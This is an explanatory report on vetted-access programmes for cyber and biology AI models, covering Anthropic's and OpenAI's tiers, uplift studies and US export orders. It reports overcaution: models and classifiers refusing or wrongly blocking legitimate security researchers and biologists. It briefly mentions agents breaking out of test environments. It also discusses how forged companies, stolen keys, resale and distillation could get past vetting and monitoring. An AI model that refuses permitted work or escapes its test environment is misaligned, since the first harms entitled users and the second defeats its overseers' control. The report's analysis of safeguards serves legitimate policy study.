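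Anthropic describes Specialized Access as a tier for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight software. It advises most operators of critical infrastructure to use Defense Access instead. But Anthropic also announced that all existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier and need no new approval for the models they already use. Most of those members joined to repair software, so some will face fewer blocks than newcomers who do the same work.

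OpenAI restricts its newest models the most. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Sol keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red approval. Daybreak is also off by default. An administrator has to enable it for particular people or projects, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the user then has to turn it on before making a request. Everyday work therefore stays under the normal safeguards, even at an approved company.

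### How a small testing firm applies

Suppose a two-year-old firm with six testers, which breaks into other companies' networks at their request, wants Red Team Access. The firm needs an account on Anthropic's Enterprise plan or developer platform, and an administrator has to apply on behalf of the whole firm. The administrator gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

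An established firm can prove that it does security work with one item, such as an accreditation from the testing body CREST or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public catalogue. This firm has neither, so it must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months, with confidential details blacked out. It must also attest that it meets the tier's security requirements. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

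Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but heavy demand was slowing these reviews. The applicant firm can use Defense Access in the meantime if it qualifies, and can reapply seven days after a refusal. After approval, the firm's administrator sets up a separate workspace, adds only members of the team named in the application and turns off API keys there.

The firm still cannot use the model for its ordinary business, because approval covers only work on its own code and systems. Testing clients' networks requires a second application, for what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week, so the firm would wait about three weeks if both reviews met their targets.

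The same firm would apply to OpenAI for Daybreak Red. OpenAI asks about the firm's security capabilities, planned work and workspace, and warns that buying a contract does not guarantee approval. The firm's staff may test a system they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, but the firm may not give clients access to Daybreak.

Honest applicants can also be refused. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed possible grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the organisation to give access, for example under the laws of the country where it operates. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These grounds concern what other people might do with the access, which a check on the applicant's own intentions would miss.

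### What the blocks stop at each tier

Anthropic tested its tiers on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of 10 challenges under each tier's safeguards. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the figure without safeguards and describes it as representing Specialized Access.

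| Access | Trials with a block | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 (68%) |
| No safeguards | None | 67.6% |

Defense Access is not meant to allow attacks of this kind, so the 46 blocks are intended. In some trials, they may have come only after the model had completed several stages. The benchmark does not measure how often the same classifiers block legitimate defensive work, and Anthropic warns approved users to expect some wrongful blocks.

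The true rates behind the last two rows may differ more than the results do. If the 50 trials were independent, a result of 34 would be compatible with a true rate between about 54% and 79%. The range is wider than that because the trials repeat the same 10 challenges and so are not fully independent. But none of the 50 trials was blocked, which is strong evidence that the Red Team classifiers impose little or no limit on operations like these. The classifiers still target ransomware and attacks on safety systems.

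At the higher tiers, safety on these tasks therefore rests on vetting, monitoring and the power to revoke access. A rough formula indicates how much more those three have to achieve. Let m be the share of applicants who intend harm, q the share of those who pass vetting, s the share of attempted operations that the model completes, and d the chance that monitoring stops a completed operation before it does damage. If each malicious user makes one attempt, the expected number of damaging operations per applicant is

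m × q × s × (1 − d).

In Anthropic's test, s rises from 0.08 at the Defense level to 0.68 at the Red Team level, a factor of 8.5. To keep the risk per applicant the same, the other terms together must fall by the same factor. As an invented example, suppose Defense vetting lets through 20% of malicious applicants and monitoring stops half of the operations at either tier. Red Team vetting could then let through only about 2.4% of malicious applicants. Real attacks may be easier or harder than the benchmark. A malicious Defense user could also try many times, although each block would give Anthropic a reason to look at the account.

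Monitoring is also harder at the Red Team level, where writing exploits is normal work. An exploit aimed at a company's server looks the same whether or not the company has paid for the test, so a reviewer needs to know who owns the target. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but that confirmation comes from the applicant.

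Both companies need records of what users do. Anthropic requires data retention to watch for misuse, and it has largely kept the programme off Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated warnings. But organisations already exempt from data retention for certain Claude models may use the programme internally with no data kept, so Anthropic will have fewer records from them if something goes wrong. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires customers with such an exemption to set up a system it calls Private Safety Processing.

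Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Revoking access prevents further misuse, but the user keeps any exploit they have already saved, so other controls are needed to stop the first attack.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 to selected Daybreak Red customers and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. Besides Red approval, an organisation needs separate approval for the model. OpenAI also verifies the organisation's security setup, and API requests must come from internet addresses on an approved list.

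Earlier specialised models differed from the public ones mainly in refusing fewer requests. OpenAI said in May that it did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It now describes GPT-6 Cyber as better than the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra at most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Someone who bypasses Astra's refusals would therefore still have a less capable model for most cyber tasks than approved users of GPT-6 Cyber.

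OpenAI reports that its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high in severity, and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. By the release, it says, they had reported 304 critical Linux findings to maintainers, with proposed patches. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report that The Vanguard USA cites, or about $1,270 per flaw. A criminal group or a small state could afford that search, which is a strong reason to keep the model from them.

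In 2023 OpenAI suggested restricting access to trusted parties as a safeguard for models at the high level, and it now relies on this safeguard for a model at the critical level. Mowshowitz called an air gap the bare minimum for a system capable of highly effective cyberattacks, but customers use GPT-6 Cyber over the internet. The list of approved addresses limits where their requests come from, but not what the model can reach once a customer gives it tools.

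OpenAI tried to address that second danger through training. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that stays within the scope researchers set, and Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI had also trained it to be more cautious about users' intentions. After its agents broke out of test environments over the summer, OpenAI included a simulation of one of those incidents in the training. It also added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and hardware keys and identity checks address only misuse.

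### What researchers have proposed

Much of this design follows research from 2025. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and to particular uses, so that an attacker has fewer routes to them. It treats these restrictions as one layer of protection, alongside monitoring, training models to refuse, and preventing theft. Vetting the use as well as the user matters because an honest firm's use of a model can be riskier in one setting than in another. Anthropic's separate approval for client work is one such check.

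*Asymmetry by Design*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, developed the idea of "differential access", which means giving defenders better access to AI capabilities than attackers have, to shift the balance towards defence. It described three approaches, each stricter than the last: promoting access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying access by default to the most dangerous. Even under the strictest approach, defenders get access first. Anthropic and OpenAI roughly follow this scale, with public code review at one end and GPT-6 Cyber near the other. Differential access works only if a developer can recognise defenders.

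Evžen Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes that a system classify the content of each answer and release dual-use material only to users verified for that kind of content. A verified penetration tester, for example, would not receive help with pathogens. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already separates whole fields in this way, leaving the safeguards on biology in place at every tier. With finer divisions, a fraudulent user would gain less from each successful deception. However, the system would depend more on the classifier, which has to recognise a forbidden subject even when a user splits the task into harmless-looking pieces.

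### Forged, stolen and resold access

A forger has to get past the photo ID, the selfie and the lookups in public registers. The route for small firms without accreditation is probably the weakest point of Red Team Access. A patient criminal can register a company, put up a website and wait a year. The two certified testers are harder to fake, but the criminal could hire them or pay to use their names. A heavily redacted test report is difficult to verify, and the firm vouches for its own background checks. Stricter proof would shut out more of the small firms that Anthropic created this route for.

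A borrowed identity defeats these checks more completely, because the documents and the person's record are genuine but someone else uses the account. OpenAI's requirement that individuals log in with a physical key makes casual sharing less convenient, but the owner can still hand over the key. Only monitoring is likely to detect the sharing, for example if the account's work changes abruptly.

The companies have stronger technical defenses against stolen credentials. An API key works for anyone who holds it, so Anthropic limits keys in the Defense tier to seven days. A key stolen at a random moment still works for three and a half days on average, which is ample time for an attack. Anthropic will end the use of API keys in that tier from 15 December and recommends a system that issues short-lived credentials to a customer's programs instead. OpenAI's address list for GPT-6 Cyber makes a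 stolen key useless unless the thief can also send requests through the customer's network. For individual Daybreak users, OpenAI disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message, which are what phishing usually captures.

These rules apply only to customers. The April breach came through a supplier, so a developer's own contractors need controls at least as strict.

Resale would let one vetted customer supply many unvetted ones. OpenAI forbids resale, proxying and third-party access under ordinary Daybreak approval. Anthropic can remove participants from its programme for serving customers without explicit approval, and it does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model. Such products would in effect give those customers access without vetting. OpenAI does, however, let firms such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into security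 products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic announced in August that Mythos 5 would also come to partners' defence tools. In these arrangements, the developer checks the supplier and the product but relies on the supplier to control the product's users.

In February 2026, before it opened either Glasswing or the older verification programme, Anthropic reported that outsiders had opened fraudulent accounts on a mass scale. The report is therefore evidence about ordinary sign-up, not about the tiers. A person who needs thousands of accounts would find it far more expensive to produce thousands of registered companies with certified testers. But an attacker who wants one exploit needs only one account, so the barrier for him is the difficulty of producing a single convincing application.

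A single account may also be useful to a group that wants to distil a model, which means training another model on its answers. OpenAI reported in November that it was seeing more such attempts. A successful attempt could reproduce some of the restricted skill in a model whose users are not vetted, and withdrawing the account afterwards would not undo that. Limiting requests is a better defence against distillation than checking identities, because distillation usually needs many answers.

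### Complaints from defenders

Security researchers have complained most about refusals. In the first months of GPT-5.5-Cyber, it often refused requests from researchers who had passed the stricter checks, and it answered only 57.3% of advanced requests in OpenAI's own test. In response, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said the new model took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed at for weeks. OpenAI published his comment in its announcement, so it is weak evidence of what users in general experienced.

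Some researchers also told TechCrunch, as The Vanguard USA reported, that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They have a good case on the newest models, where Blue often gives independent researchers nothing beyond the public version. Individuals can rarely get Red, and Anthropic does not offer them its Red Team tier. Blocking a verified researcher from work that GLM-5.3 can do gives little protection, because attackers can download that model.

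OpenAI has only partly addressed this complaint. It first said it was working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers, then did so for Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval, which does not help a researcher working alone. It went back to requiring Red approval for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic says it is refining its classifiers to reduce wrongful blocks in every tier.

The other complaint is about data, because a tester's prompts can contain a client's unfixed flaws, and a store of such records would be valuable to an intruder. OpenAI told customers they can still opt out of having their Daybreak use become training data, according to a CyberScoop report cited by The Vanguard USA, but opting out does not stop OpenAI from keeping the records. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards service will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control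 while safeguards against misuse stay in place. The service was not yet generally available in autumn 2026, and until it is, most approved testers have to let Anthropic hold the records.

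## Biology and chemistry: access for vetted scientists

Mowshowitz thought vetting users was most likely to work in biology and chemistry. OpenAI has relied on vetting since 16 April 2026, when it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, for approved companies in the United States. Early customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific. OpenAI requires customers to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and confine the model to approved users on secure systems (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). It opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in June (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*) and ended the trial phase on 11 September.

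### What approved scientists receive

Public chatbots refuse many questions about pathogens, no matter who asks. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, which relays a TIME article, reports that James Diggans, vice-president for policy and biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, called this frustrating but probably right.

The June 2026 version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refuses much less. OpenAI built it by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data, and taught it to answer sophisticated biology questions while still refusing requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes vetted access as the "primary safeguard". In OpenAI's more widely available flagship models, classifiers also block dangerous answers as they appear, but for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 they only flag activity for review, so a harmful answer may reach the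 user before anyone looks at it.

GPT-Rosalind-6 followed on 30 October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same trained parameters as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. On a set of questions about biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%, Astra 29.2% and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 1.8%. GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% right and Astra 63.3%. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model did not refuse gives about 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89% for Astra. This calculation is rough because OpenAI scored the most frequent of 32 answers to each question, but it suggests that Astra scored lower only because it refused more questions.

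An outsider who got past Astra's safeguards would therefore have roughly the same capability as approved scientists. The check on GPT-Rosalind's customers achieves little unless the public model's safeguards hold, because it withholds little extra capability from outsiders, unlike the check on GPT-6 Cyber's customers.

Outside testers found a weakness in those safeguards in autumn 2026. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released the model on 17 November. An early version with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models tested in the same way had refused more often. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Versions with all their safeguards on had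 refused throughout, so the classifiers would have blocked the requests that the model itself did not refuse, a second layer of protection that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 lacks.

### Checks on organisations and their staff

OpenAI vets organisations but depends largely on each approved organisation to judge which of its scientists may use the model. It reviews an applicant's mission, planned use, research governance and ability to control access. For applicants outside government, it also verifies the business and screens it for compliance problems, partly to exclude fraudulent applicants and those it could not hold to account. An approved customer must give access only to people with a legitimate need, limit that access to what their work requires, and maintain controls against misuse by insiders. Infobae reported that qualified staff must also review the model's output before it informs experiments,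 publications or important decisions.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two access tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. It offers version 5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than the Research tier. The Research tier is for advanced biology and includes GPT-Rosalind-6. Discovery customers need a further review to get access to it.

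A company applies through an authorised employee whose identity OpenAI verifies. An owner or administrator must separately accept the terms and activate access. The head of a laboratory at an American university can apply under an academic plan, which does not include the API. Approval covers only that laboratory. Customers in both tiers may use the model only for internal work and may not build it into a product for outsiders.

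In late May, OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense, which pays for access for vetted developers who build tools against epidemics. It also opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US and allied government bodies that work on public health or biodefence. It had briefed the White House and several federal agencies on the plan, according to *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026). The permitted work includes modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early, and developing diagnostic tests, vaccines and treatments.

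OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names several partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, combines AI with simulation and laboratory tests to design medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to screen enzymes for treatments and study emerging threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, also has access. Fourth Eon and SecureDNA use the model to screen DNA orders, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

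The application form for OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* has sections on biosecurity and access controls, and OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan to share their results publicly. Sharing makes defensive tools more useful, but it also makes the results available to people OpenAI has not vetted. Reviewers therefore need to examine what a project will publish as carefully as who will have access to the model.

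Anthropic relied more on blocking at first. Its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 blocked many ordinary biology questions until an August update cut these wrongful blocks by about 85%, according to Hindustan Times. In September, Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists more access. It also said it had repeatedly stopped attempted misuse, including research that could have supported work on biological weapons.

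The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research with AI and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reported £100 million in government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to its advanced models. The lab could help assess the companies' safeguards from outside, but OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it would need to assess, are also its largest potential backers.

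### Why excluding attackers matters more than in cybersecurity

The argument for vetting in biology starts from the premise that few people need the most dangerous knowledge. In the United States, organisations that keep certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, must register with the government. A little over 200 organisations were registered in recent years, whereas Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of defenders to need advanced cyber tools.

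GPT-Rosalind serves a much wider group than those 200 organisations, since most drug developers never handle a select agent. The small number of pathogen laboratories is therefore a good argument for a narrow tier in virology, but a weaker one for OpenAI's whole programme. OpenAI did limit the model's strengths somewhat by not training GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology or on making biological threats, and the model scored below the ordinary GPT-5.5 on a virology test.

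Biologists also tend to work in universities and companies that already verify degrees and references, and where biosafety committees review risky experiments. A criminal would find it harder to fake a virology laboratory than a security consultancy, because a laboratory needs premises, equipment and usually a record of published work. But most of these checks assess competence and safety, and few would reveal that a competent person intends harm.

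Another premise is that outsiders without expertise gain the most from a model. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, an essay about models accessed through an API, describes a small group that wants to cause mass death but has no leading experts. Its members get stuck, and human experts would refuse to help them. A model could give them many hours of advice, but they would probably have to ask it hundreds or thousands of questions.

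This need for repeated help makes them easier to catch. If monitoring detects each harmful question with probability c, and detections are independent, the chance of catching a user within k questions is

1 − (1 − c)^k.

In the essay's example, a monitor that detects only 5% of harmful questions would still have a 99.4% chance of catching a user who asks 100 of them. Identity checks make each detection more useful, because a banned user cannot easily return under another name and the police can find them.

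Biological attacks can also be extremely deadly, so excluding even a few attackers is valuable. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. Steph Guerra, a biosecurity researcher at the policy institute RAND, fears that AI could make an engineered pandemic on that scale more feasible (interview in RAND, 2026). In the essay's example, each attacker has about a 0.6% chance of escaping detection. If 200 people tried independently, the chance that at least one would get all the help they needed would be about 70%. If vetting kept out all but ten of them, it would be about 6%.

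Cybercrime usually does its damage through many smaller attacks. The essay suggests that a developer trying to keep damage below $100 million might tolerate up to 100,000 criminal requests, whereas a few hundred could be too many in biology.

Defenses also take much longer to develop and deploy in biology than in software, where developers need about two weeks to patch a serious flaw. CEPI aims to produce a vaccine against a new epidemic threat in 100 days, and health services must then give it to people one by one. In May 2026, the World Health Organization declared an emergency over an outbreak of the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, which had no licensed vaccine. Defenders cannot prepare a vaccine for every pathogen an attacker might choose or design, so a few months' head start helps them less than it helps browser developers.

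A head start still helps with defences that work against many diseases, such as early-warning systems, although these can take years to build. They would be useful even if no attack ever came. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* counts natural outbreaks and accidental releases as biological threats alongside deliberate misuse.

The essay proposed removing much of the biology from a developer's main model and offering it only through a separate service with identity checks. OpenAI instead offers GPT-6.2 Astra to the public without vetting, although the model reaches the high level for biological and chemical capability, as Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Only refusals, classifiers and monitoring restrict how people use that capability.

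### How much models help novices

Two studies published in 2026 measured uplift directly, and they appear to conflict. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet and the AI models of the time, while the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together represented the main steps of a virology project. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

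The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. By a standard approximation, the true difference could be anywhere from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the model group. Models might therefore have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could be due to chance. The widest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

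In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four task sets with expert results, novices with models outperformed experts who had only the internet. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

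| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Physical laboratory | Computer |
| Comparison | Novices with models or with the internet alone | Novices with models or with the internet alone |
| Main result | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without | About four times the accuracy with models |
| Main weakness | Too few successes to rule out a large effect | No physical work |

The results are compatible if manual skill is the main obstacle. A written answer can identify a likely mistake, but a novice still has to handle living cells without contaminating them, and may not notice what has gone wrong. That would make vetting less urgent as a safeguard against complete beginners, because public models would not yet get them as far as a weapon. But the laboratory trial used models more than a year older than GPT-6.2 Astra, and a newer model may guide a beginner much better.

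Anthropic has reported stronger effects for people who already have resources. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, according to Hindustan Times. These conclusions rest partly on the company's own judgement, and a randomised trial would be better evidence, but they cast doubt on the premise that outsiders without expertise gain most. A well-funded team with trained biologists may gain more, and it is also more likely to pass a vetting check.

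### The expert as attacker

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's infectious-disease institute, had sent them. Ivins had a security clearance and worked with anthrax as part of his job. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011, a committee of the US National Research Council found that the laboratory evidence alone could not definitively establish where the spores came from.

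If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker would have passed almost any check an AI developer could make. He had a real employer, recognised expertise and a good reason to ask about anthrax. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later concluded that the army should have denied Ivins his clearance because of his psychiatric history, which investigators could have found at the time. Better vetting might have excluded him, but it would have required medical information that OpenAI does not request from GPT-Rosalind's users.

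US rules for people who handle dangerous pathogens became stricter after the 2001 anthrax letters. Anyone who wants access to a select agent now needs clearance from the FBI, which searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records and must repeat the check at least every three years. Federal law excludes several groups, including unlawful drug users and people under indictment for serious crimes. For the most dangerous agents, laboratories must also assess a person's suitability before granting access and keep watching for warning signs afterwards. Colleagues are expected to report worrying behaviour.

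An AI developer could use these checks by limiting its most sensitive virology features to people who already have clearance. This would add ongoing supervision by people who see the scientist at work. But the rules cover possessing, using and transferring dangerous material, so a scientist who only asks a model for advice does not need clearance. Many researchers who could misuse a model therefore never go through the process. Clearance also mainly shows that the authorities have found no reason to refuse it.

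Trust in experts is a weaker safeguard when a model can help them create a new agent, because the model then gives them a capability they did not already have. OpenAI's 2025 framework places this capability at the critical level if the new threat would be highly dangerous. Mowshowitz doubted that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that level in biology, but he was not confident.

OpenAI is trying to measure some of the relevant abilities. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so a model cannot have read the answers. A second test, EUREKA-Bench, measures whether a model can invent new, accurate prediction methods in computational biology, with novelty graded separately. In a third, from Sequitur Research,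 the model runs a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. These abilities would be valuable in a drug company and could also shorten a skilled attacker's work.

Monitoring would also be less likely to catch experts. They know which question matters, and their ordinary work gives them a plausible reason to ask it. If an expert needed ten answers where a novice needed 100, the monitor that detects 5% of harmful questions would catch the expert only about 40% of the time. If the expert needed only one answer, that would fall to 5%. A commenter on the essay raised this problem and added that models better than human experts would attract governments, which can already hire specialists to do what weaker models can do. The reply under the essay suggested that a person might have to screen every request to a narrow, highly capable biology system. That would be affordable for a few virologists,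 but hardly for every customer of GPT-Rosalind.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

The argument for vetting is weaker for chemical weapons. The chemical industry employs far more people than pathogen research, and chemical agents do not spread from person to person, so an attack usually kills fewer people than a pandemic could. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists, ample money and its own production plant, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult also tried to use biological agents, but caused no known deaths with them.

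Aum bought equipment and chemicals through companies it controlled. An AI developer that checked only business registrations and scientific qualifications might have approved one of those companies. Examining the company's research and customers would have been more likely to expose it. The Chemical Weapons Convention adds a separate barrier by requiring member states to declare and control certain ingredients.

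GPT-Rosalind is also a chemistry tool. OpenAI tests it on medicinal chemistry, including predicting how toxic a possible drug might be, and reported that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 49.6% on these tasks, up from 28.9% for version 5.5. Chemists need such predictions to avoid harming patients, but a poisoner could use them to choose a substance. Knowing who employs a user helps to distinguish these purposes, although many chemists have a legitimate reason to ask about toxicity.

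The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large industrial facilities, and governments guard existing stocks. A government with such facilities can employ its own physicists and does not need an account with an AI company. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and the sources used in hospitals and industry are easier to obtain. Licensing and guarding those sources does more to prevent an attack than vetting people who ask an AI model about radiation. Vetting can still keep useful technical advice in both fields from unvetted users, but it is a minor barrier compared with control of the materials.

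### Biological models that anyone can download

Besides chatbots, the relevant AI systems include biological design models, which learn patterns from DNA or proteins and generate new sequences, roughly as a language model generates text. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre, used two of these models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory and killed the bacterium *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times. These viruses do not infect people and might help doctors treat bacterial infections.

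Anyone can download the Evo models, so a person whom OpenAI refuses access to GPT-Rosalind can still use them. Evo's makers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data to reduce the danger, but they cannot control what data someone later adds to a downloaded copy. Design models can also be much smaller than the leading chatbots, so more people can afford to adapt them.

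A design is still far from a weapon, because the user has to know what to ask for, recognise a promising result, make it and test it. A general-purpose model could help a less skilled person with some of these steps, so vetting and safeguards on general models may still reduce the danger from design models. These measures make less difference with an expert who can already operate the tools.

OpenAI compares its models with freely available tools. In one test, a model had to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins. OpenAI would have considered the ability significant if the model beat a free design program at least 80% of the time, but GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell far short of that. At least for this task, a skilled attacker would lose little by being denied the model.

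### Defences beyond the model

RAND published a strategy in August 2026 that combines nine measures, on the principle that an attacker can get round any one of them. It distinguishes three dangers: AI could lower the barriers to acquiring a weapon, help someone evade controls on materials, or help create agents that do not exist in nature. Vetted access addresses all three, but only for models that a developer controls. According to Hindustan Times, the strategy also includes screening the ingredients of a weapon, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks.

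Screening DNA orders is especially important because it also covers people who use open models. A company that makes DNA can compare an order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer before shipping it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have urged the US government to make this screening universal, but Congress had not passed a law to do so by autumn 2026. Without one, an attacker can look for a supplier that does not screen. A new design may also differ from every known dangerous sequence. Google DeepMind has demonstrated a watermark for AI-designed proteins that might help screeners recognise them, although someone using an open model could leave it out.

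DNA screening would not necessarily stop an insider. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters worked in a laboratory that already held the bacterium, so he would not have needed to order anything. The laboratory itself has the best chance of stopping such a person, by keeping strict records of its stocks, banning work alone with them, and having colleagues report warning signs.

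## The US orders of June 2026: who decides who is trusted

In the cases above, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves whom to trust. In June 2026 the US government overrode Anthropic's choice, and two weeks later it helped choose the first customers for a new OpenAI model.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, whose classifiers pass blocked cybersecurity and biology requests to the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, in the United States and abroad, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it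 switched both models off for everyone.

OpenAI was then preparing to release GPT-5.6 Sol. Two White House offices asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June with about 20 customers, whom it did not name. The same day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". His department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public.

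### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation, section 744.22(b), that covers goods and technology at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

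Both grounds already existed, but Mayer Brown considered this use of them unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. The department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although its own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it. Lutnick also applied a rule about particular countries to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

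Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of new models. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* reports that the order expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements. Lutnick relied on export law, so he did not formally contradict the order. But a developer that had read the order would not have expected to need a licence for a model already on sale.

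### What is public about the reasons

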